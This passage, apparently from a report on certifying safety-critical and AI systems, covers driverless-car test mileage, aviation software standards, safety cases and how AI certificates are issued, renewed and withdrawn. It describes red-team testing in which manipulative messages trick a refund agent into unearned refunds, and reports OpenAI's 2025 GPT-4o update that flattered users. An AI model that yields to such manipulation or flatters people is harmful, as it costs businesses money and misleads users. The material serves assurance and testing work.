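### How many miles for a driverless car?

Cars have a less demanding target, since human drivers crash far more often than airliners do. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat American drivers. The table gives the results at 95 per cent confidence. If the cars really are 20 per cent better, the distances in the last column would give them an 80 per cent chance of showing it.

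| Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic, because they are calculated as if the rate for human drivers were known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and official counts miss many injuries and minor crashes.

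The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who states this assumption and still defends the conclusion that a company whose only evidence is accident-free driving has to wait a long time before claiming an acceptable level of safety. A strict statistician would start counting again after every software update, but a lenient one would keep the old miles by assuming that the update made nothing worse. The certifier needs to find out whether that assumption is true.

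A company therefore cannot show by test driving, before launch, that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Regulators could let the cars onto the road anyway. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes two possible outcomes. The cars might improve faster and save more lives overall, or a crash by an immature car might provoke a backlash that stops the industry. If regulators take that risk, they need evidence other than test driving to base the decision on.

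### Grading the evidence by the severity of failure

Aviation has long relied on evidence about how engineers developed the software. The aircraft's designers work out the worst effect each function's failure could have. That effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that American and European regulators accept.

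| Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| None | None | E | 0 |

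The objectives include checking that the requirements are complete, that the code meets them, and that the tests exercise all of the code. At higher levels, people other than the developers must check more of the work.

Nobody can derive a failure rate from the 71 objectives. Regulators accept them because careful development should leave fewer faults, and because airliners developed this way have a very good record. That record is evidence, but it comes from conventional software written by experienced companies. The method also depends on judging correctly at the start how severe a failure would be. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software behaved as specified, but Boeing had misjudged how pilots would cope when a faulty sensor triggered it.

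### What DO-178C takes for granted

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why the standard does not fit learned software. The three work for companies that make helicopters and avionics and want a workable route to approval, but regulators in North America and Europe agree with their explanation.

DO-178C assumes that engineers fully specify the software's behaviour before they build it. They cannot do that for a learned system, such as one trained on photographs to find the runway for a pilot.

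The standard also assumes that each piece of code traces back to a requirement. If an inspector finds a line that serves no requirement, the programmer has to justify or remove it. An inspector can't trace the numbers in a neural network this way, because no single number exists to meet a particular requirement.

Structural coverage, the share of code that the tests execute, is also a less useful safeguard for neural networks than for conventional software. In conventional software, a line that no test has executed may be a sign of a missing test or an unwanted function. The program that runs a neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, whatever the image, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage. According to slides from Collins Aerospace (2023), such coverage cannot reveal unintended behaviour or gaps in the training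 data.

Finally, engineers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller computer in the aircraft. The conversion can change the network's outputs, and rounding causes the same problem for proofs about networks.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its substitute for the missing evidence learning assurance. It means systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process, until there is adequate confidence that the network performs as required and copes with new and slightly altered inputs. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's guidance, the developer of the runway system would have to do the following:

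- **Operating domain:** State where the system is meant to work, for instance in daylight, with visibility above 5 kilometres, on paved runways at least 30 metres wide.
- **Data:** Set requirements for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of the photographs, and check that they are met across the whole domain. A collection with no snow-covered runways would fail unless the domain excluded snow.
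- **Training:** Finish training on the ground, freeze the network, and keep records that link the frozen version to its data and settings.
- **Verification:** Measure performance on separate data, test the effect of small disturbances, and put a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do on new images.
- **Installation:** Show that conversion for the aircraft's computer has not made the network worse.

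The numerical limit on new images is the hardest of these to supply, because the theoretical limits for large networks are often too loose to be useful. EASA has run a research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods. Developers must also explain the network's outputs well enough for engineers to investigate faults and pilots to use the network. Where nobody can fully explain the network, EASA expects additional safeguards. For example, a conventional program could compare the runway's apparent position with a map.

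According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained on labelled examples, and will not accept them in software or hardware at level A or B. A developer cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

That restriction makes sense. A function at level C has a target of one failure in 100,000 hours, which takes about 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate. A hundred aircraft could fly that many in about four months. At level C and below, developers can therefore back up evidence about the learning process with a direct measurement of the failure rate. At level A they would have to rely on the process alone, and nobody yet has a record showing that good learning processes produce safe networks.

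America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual applications and worries that the new standards focus too much on process. It wants evidence about the network as installed, including its expected error, its sensitivity to changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The FAA's approach is better for low-criticality functions, where such evidence is practical to gather.

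### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA's rules are unfinished. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, tie the work to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA published its first proposal on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet responded to them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The proposal is general, and a further one, which Bailey (2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*) expected in 2026, is to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

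EASA's June 2026 draft widens its guidance to cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA 2026). The comment period closed in August.

Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard for learned software, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, as a counterpart to DO-178C for conventional software. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The first issue covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before use, and developers can't apply it above level C. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

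Forecasts of when the first system would be approved have been too optimistic or remain unconfirmed. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, by Warwick, reported that the Swiss company Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 for a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. A buyer should ask for the approval document itself rather than rely on an expected date.

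The best-documented step so far is narrower and concerns a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore it. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built the network, and its software is at level D. The FAA agreed in writing on what evidence would show that the network meets the rules. That evidence covers the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results. The agreement settles how to seek approval but does not approve a product. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report on research that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

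### Safety cases and UL 4600

A developer without an established list of objectives can argue for safety directly by writing a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It starts with a main claim, such as "this car can carry passengers without a driver in central Phoenix". The developer divides this into smaller claims: the car detects pedestrians, it stops safely if a sensor fails, and the company will notice if the streets change. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, which might be a test, a proof, an audit or an analysis of past crashes.

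The structure of a safety case lets a reviewer see which evidence each claim depends on. Suppose the main claim includes driving at night, but the evidence on pedestrians comes from daytime tests. A reviewer could miss that gap in a pile of impressive test reports, but in a well-written safety case they can point to the claim that lacks support.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation UL first published in April 2020, is built around such a case. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the argument must address, and requires assessment by someone independent of the developers. Once the product is in use, the company must also track measurements that would show if one of the claims was wrong. For example, if the case assumes that the car misjudges a cyclist's path at most once in 10,000 encounters, the company has to keep counting how often this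 happens.

UL 4600 does not set a minimum number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. The developer proposes what counts as acceptable risk and defends it. Conformity therefore means that the developer has made a complete enough argument, and a buyer still has to read the main claim to find out how safe the car is supposed to be. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, ED-324's drafters drew on UL 4600.

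Leveson, whose experiment undermined the argument for redundant software, is also a prominent critic of safety cases. She argues that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a car is safe will look for reasons why it is safe, and may stop when the document looks convincing. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

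A 2006 accident illustrates her objection. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its preparation had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The people involved had treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

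Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias comes from wanting approval, so an engineer ticking off DO-178C's objectives is prone to it too. A written argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. Some methods now require authors to record every serious doubt about a claim and explain how they resolved it. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but to shorten them and rename them "risk cases".

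The reply is persuasive only if someone with enough time, access and independence actually attacks the argument. A reviewer the developer picks and pays has the same incentives as Gujarat's pollution auditors. A regulator should therefore appoint the reviewer, ask for the strongest case against approval, and read that case first.

### Who approves a car

In the United States, no authority approves a new car model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer itself certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, a self-declaration in ISO/IEC's terms. The federal road-safety agency can later test cars, investigate defects and order recalls. Its standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but do not include a driving test for software. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and California requires permits.

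Most other large car markets, including the European Union and Japan, follow rules written through the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In these markets, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle or system before sale, usually after a designated technical service has tested it. Other countries that apply the same regulation accept the approval. In December 2021, the German authority approved a Mercedes-Benz system under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated driving within motorway lanes. The regulation requires the car to avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. The authority examines the manufacturer's safety processes and the results of track and road tests.

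UNECE has also drafted a regulation for automated driving systems in general. A working party agreed on the text in January 2026 and sent it to UNECE's vehicle-regulation forum for a vote in June. The regulation relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and reports on how the cars perform in use. If the forum adopts it in June, countries would have six months to object before it takes effect, so no authority could approve a car under it before the very end of 2026.

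American manufacturers can introduce a new system without waiting for a regulation to cover it, but the public may be the first outsiders to discover a fault. Under the UNECE rules, an outside authority examines the evidence before the new system is introduced. The authority cannot measure the death rate in advance either, for the reasons Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it can refuse a safety case with an obvious flaw. Because the safety case for a driverless car relies so heavily on argument, that power is worth some delay.

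### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has now driven a distance that was only hypothetical when Kalra and Paddock wrote. The company reports an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026).

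This is strong evidence about injuries. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's table, human drivers would have about 208 reported injuries over 270 million miles. Waymo's benchmark differs because it counts crashes rather than injuries and uses drivers in similar conditions, but an 82 per cent reduction in numbers of that size is not plausibly due to chance. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends partly on which human drivers it counts as comparable, but an error in that choice would have to be very large to erase the difference.

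The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Human drivers would have about three deaths over the same 270 million miles. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have roughly a 5 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death, so even a record of no deaths would only just meet the usual standard of proof that Waymo's cars are safer. To show a death rate 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, Waymo would need about 40 times as many miles.

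A good average does not guarantee good behaviour in every situation either. Fortune reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but a week later it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), Waymo had issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which did not yet have a fix.

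The injury figures are compatible with the freeway incident. Suppose a car meets such a closure once in a million miles and mishandles one in ten. Over 270 million miles, that is 27 dangerous mistakes, but if none causes an injury, the injury rate doesn't change. Cars with the same software can also repeat the same mistake on the same night, whereas human drivers' mistakes vary more. The 270 million miles were also driven over years with many software versions, so they are weaker evidence about the version now on the road.

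A certifier could accept Waymo's mileage as evidence for a claim about injury crashes on the kinds of road where the cars have mostly driven. For construction closures, the certifier should require staged tests with their own pass threshold, and count every turn into a closed lane as a failure, even if no one is hurt.

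## Issuing, renewing and withdrawing a certificate

Waymo's 270 million miles were driven on many software versions, so a certifier who relies on them has to decide which miles still count as evidence. The same problem affects almost every certificate for a learned system, because the supplier will probably change the system before the certificate expires. Whether a buyer can tell that the system has changed depends on what the certifier wrote down.

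### What belongs on the certificate and in the report

The general rules for management-system certifiers, reproduced in NABCB's checklist, require a certificate to identify at least the client and its sites, the standard and its edition, the scope, the certifier, and the start and expiry dates. Each certificate must also have a unique code, and a revised certificate must be distinguishable from the one it replaces. These details establish who holds which certificate, but the buyer of a product also needs to know which version passed and how well it did.

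A certificate should be short enough for people to read, so some details can go into a report, as long as buyers can get a copy.

| | On the certificate | In the report |
|---|---|---|
| System | Name, version and underlying model | Identifiers of the model file, prompts, tools, settings and permissions |
| Intended use | Task, users and conditions | Full definition of the population of cases |
| Criteria | Requirement and pass threshold | Reasons for the threshold and the date the parties fixed it |
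| Results | Measured rate and its upper bound | Trials, failures, subgroup results, discarded trials and earlier attempts |
| Exclusions | Uses and attacks outside the test | Known weaknesses |
| Assessor | Laboratory, certification body and their accreditation numbers | Who chose and paid them, and their other business with the supplier |
| Validity | Issue and expiry dates, and changes that end validity sooner | Schedule of later checks and what the supplier must report |

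Suppose a laboratory sends 1,049 manipulative messages to the shop's refund agent, and four of them obtain a refund the sender was not owed. The supplier could advertise the result like this:

> Our refund agent is certified secure and blocks 99.6 per cent of attacks.

The certifier could describe the same result like this:

> Refund agent 2.4, with base model M1, prompt 17 and a refund limit of $200, met the requirement that fewer than 1 per cent of manipulative messages obtain an unearned refund. In the August 2026 test, four of 1,049 manipulative messages in English obtained one (0.38 per cent, with an upper bound of 0.87 per cent at 95 per cent confidence). An earlier version failed this test in June. The test did not cover attackers who adapt to the agent, or mistakes with honest customers. This certificate expires on 31 August 2027, or as soon as the base model, prompt, tools or refund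 limit changes.

The advertised figure is accurate, but a shop can't plan with it. Using the certifier's version, a shop that receives 500 manipulative messages a month can estimate that it will lose at most about four refunds a month on average, or roughly $900, as long as its attackers resemble those in the test.

### Why certificates go out of date

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed bad decisions and encouraged angry or impulsive behaviour, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said the update had done well in its standard tests and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. The company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and it released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It later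 suspected that a new training signal, based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. A certificate for the previous version would have remained accurate about that version while millions of people used a different one with the same name.

An update can also break a product without making the model less capable. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave GPT-4 the same programming problems in March and June 2023. The share of its answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person could have deleted the marks, but a program that ran the answers automatically would have failed.

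The supplier can also invalidate a certificate without changing the model. Raising the refund limit from $200 to $2,000 doesn't change the failure rate, but it can make each failure ten times as expensive. If the shop starts to serve customers in Spanish, the English-language test no longer covers everyone who uses the agent.

The agent's failure rate can rise even if the supplier and the shop change nothing, because attackers learn new tricks. Suppose the agent yields to 0.2 per cent of ordinary manipulative messages but to 20 per cent of those that use a newly published trick. Once 5 per cent of manipulative messages use the trick, the failure rate is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 20, or 1.19 per cent, and the agent no longer meets the 1 per cent limit.

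### How four schemes deal with change

Some schemes recheck by the calendar and others when something changes.

| Scheme | Trigger | Subject of the new check | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Every year, plus changes the client reports | Parts of the management system in the first two years, all of it in the third | The certification body |
| AIUC-1 | At least every three months, plus a yearly reassessment | The agent's behaviour each quarter, the supplier's controls each year | The company behind the standard |
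| EU AI Act | A "substantial modification", or expiry of the certificate | Compliance with the Act's requirements | The provider or, where one is involved, the notified body |
| FDA change control plan | A change described in the plan | Whatever the authorised plan prescribes | The maker within the plan, the FDA outside it |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the German certifier DEKRA lasts up to three years, with two surveillance audits before recertification (DEKRA's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification for AI Management Systems*). Each surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the initial audit (Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*). The auditors need not cover the whole management system each time, but they must review the company's internal audits, its handling of complaints and any changes.

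Between audits, the company must promptly tell its certifier about anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. Examples in the rules reproduced by NABCB include new owners, new key staff, new sites and major process changes. They do not include a new model in a product, and a company with good procedures for introducing models could reasonably think it need not report one. That is acceptable for a certificate about procedures, but it makes the certificate poor evidence about the version now on sale.

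An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, provided technical tests take place at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which supplies customer-service agents. These tests give much better evidence about the product than a yearly management audit does. Still, if a supplier updates its agent monthly, two out of three versions may go without an outside test.

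The supplier's own staff have to approve important changes. According to the requirements attached to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, the supplier should define which changes need approval, such as a new model, a major change to the prompt, or any change that moves evaluation results by 10 per cent. That last threshold is far too coarse for rare failures. If the evaluation measures the share of attacks blocked, an agent's score could fall from 99.6 to 90 per cent without requiring approval, even though the share of attacks that succeed would have risen 25-fold.

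AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard, runs the recurring tests and issues the certificate. Auditors accredited for the standard assess the supplier's controls. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance, but rechecks by an independent laboratory would give buyers a better reason to trust the results than disclosure does.

The EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

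The definition of a substantial change rightly depends on the change's effects, since a small edit to a prompt can matter more than a large edit to the code. But where the Act allows internal control, the provider judges whether its own change is substantial, and must pay for another assessment if it decides that it is. A provider with a notified body's certificate must report changes that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether they require a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

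Certificates also expire. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits their validity to four years for systems in the areas listed in Annex III and five years for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, and allows extensions only after reassessment. Four years is a long time for a learned system, so it matters a lot how strictly providers and notified bodies interpret a "substantial" change. There is little practice to go by because the duties for high-risk systems were postponed and do not apply yet. For AI built into products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

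A 2022 American law lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to the FDA. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application, provided it follows the method and the results meet the plan's criteria.

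For example, the maker of software like IDx-DR might plan to support a second camera model. Its plan could require photographs of 500 new patients taken with both cameras, and allow the change only if sensitivity falls by no more than two percentage points. The maker commits to the test and the threshold before it has any results, which is the main advantage of such a plan, but it normally runs the test itself. In its guidance, the FDA asks for specific changes that the maker can verify, so a plan to "switch to the best model available next year" would probably be too vague.

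The refund agent would benefit from a similar plan, with an outside laboratory running the tests. It would also need testing on a fixed schedule, because new attacks can appear even when the agent hasn't changed.

### A certified agent gets a new base model

Suppose the supplier replaces base model M1 with M2 but keeps the same prompt, tools and refund limit. AIUC recommends targeted reassessment if someone can demonstrate which parts the change does not affect, but a new base model leaves few parts unaffected.

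The audit of the supplier's staff training and complaint handling carries over. The evidence for the $200 limit also carries over if ordinary software enforces the limit and M2 has no other way to send money. The laboratory only has to check that M2's refund requests still reach that software in the expected format. The GPT-4 programming results suggest that it should not assume they do.

The case definition, sampling plan and pass thresholds also carry over. If M2's developer could have collected the old test messages, the laboratory should write new ones by the same method.

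Any claim about how often the agent fails needs fresh trials. The table gives the numbers for an invented certificate with three such claims, each at 95 per cent confidence.

| Claim | New trials | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of manipulative messages obtain an unearned refund | 1,049 messages | 5 |
| Fewer than 0.5% of attempts obtain another customer's data | 947 messages | 1 |
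| Fewer than 5% of skilled testers obtain an unearned refund within two days | 59 testers | 0 |

In total, the tests require 1,996 messages, which a laboratory could send in a day or two, plus 118 days of skilled work. If the supplier cannot afford the testers immediately, the certifier could issue a narrower certificate that omits the last claim.

M1's good result would count in M2's favour if successive models were known to have similar failure rates, but the GPT-4o update is a reason not to assume this. A test of 100 messages is too small to support the 1 per cent claim, but it can reject a bad model. If M2 fails 5 per cent of the time, 100 independent messages will expose at least one failure more than 99 per cent of the time. The supplier should therefore try M2 on practice messages before paying for the full test.

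Meanwhile, the supplier can keep selling version 2.4 with M1. If M1's developer shuts it down before the tests finish, the supplier will have no certified version to sell, so it should negotiate a long notice period when it first chooses a model.

### Suspension and withdrawal

Under the general rules in NABCB's checklist, a certifier must suspend a management-system certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to allow audits on schedule. The certificate is then temporarily invalid. The certifier restores it once the company has solved the problem, and otherwise withdraws it or reduces its scope. Suspensions usually last no more than six months. The certifier can also audit at short notice to investigate a complaint.

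EU notified bodies have similar powers. If a system no longer meets the Act's requirements, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The European Commission explains that the body must give reasons and that an appeal procedure must be available. Giving the provider a deadline is reasonable for a gap in the documentation, but if a face-recognition system has begun to misidentify people, the body should restrict its use while the provider repairs it.

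TRUSTe revoked certification only twice in ten years, which shows how rarely a certifier might use this power. A buyer could ask a certifier how many certificates it has suspended or withdrawn. A certifier with hundreds of clients and no suspensions may have excellent clients, but it should be able to describe what its surveillance has found.

A company that loses its certificate must stop using advertising that mentions the certificate. If the certifier only reduces the certificate's scope, the company must amend the advertising. A certifier that discovers misuse of its mark can demand a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicise the offence or go to court. Clients may not put a management-system certifier's mark on laboratory test reports, since readers could think the certifier vouched for the results.

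### Public registers

Management-system certifiers must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid, though in exceptional cases they may restrict some information, for instance for a client's security. The rules don't require them to publish a register, but many have searchable lists, and the IAF CertSearch database collects accredited management-system certificates from different certifiers. If a certificate is missing from such a database, the buyer should ask the certifier before concluding that it is false.

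The EU AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems in the Annex III areas. The provider must enter the system's name, intended purpose and status. If a notified body issued a certificate, the provider must also enter its number and expiry date and include a copy. Entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. In most other areas, a buyer will find the provider's own declaration but no certificate.

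According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*, notified bodies must also tell the national authority that oversees them about any certificate they refuse, restrict, suspend or withdraw. They must tell other notified bodies about refusals, which makes it harder for a provider to keep applying until it finds a lenient one. Buyers would benefit from the same information, but the Act does not give them a right to it.

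### Checking that a certificate is genuine and covers the product

A badge on a website is easy to copy, and a genuine certificate may cover another product or an old version. A buyer can check both in an afternoon:

1. Ask the supplier for the full certificate and the report. Note the unique code, scope, version and dates.
2. Contact the certifier through its own website, not through a link from the supplier, and ask whether the certificate is currently valid, suspended or withdrawn.
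3. Look up the certifier and the laboratory on the accreditation body's website, and check that their accreditation covers this standard or test. For an EU notified body, look in NANDO. A CE mark followed by a four-digit number indicates that a notified body took part. Without a number, the mark rests on the provider's own declaration.
4. Ask the supplier in writing for the version, base model, prompt version, tools and permissions of the product it will deliver, and compare them with the report.
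5. Ask for the most recent surveillance or retest report and a list of changes since then.

Buyers are most likely to skip the fourth step, which is often the most important one for AI. If the supplier delivers a model file, the buyer's engineers can compute its hash, a short code that in practice changes if anything in the file does, and compare it with the hash in the report. A buyer of an online service never sees the file, so it must rely on the supplier's word and its own spot checks. For example, it could run the laboratory's published practice cases every month and investigate if the results change sharply.

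AIUC warns banks that a provider's certificate does not establish that the bank has configured the system properly. If the shop raises the refund limit or connects the agent to its customer database, it may be using a configuration that nobody has tested, even if it bought the certified version.

The purchase contract should cover later changes. It can require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, prompt or tools, to report any suspension of the certificate within a few days, and to let the buyer keep the certified version until the new one passes.
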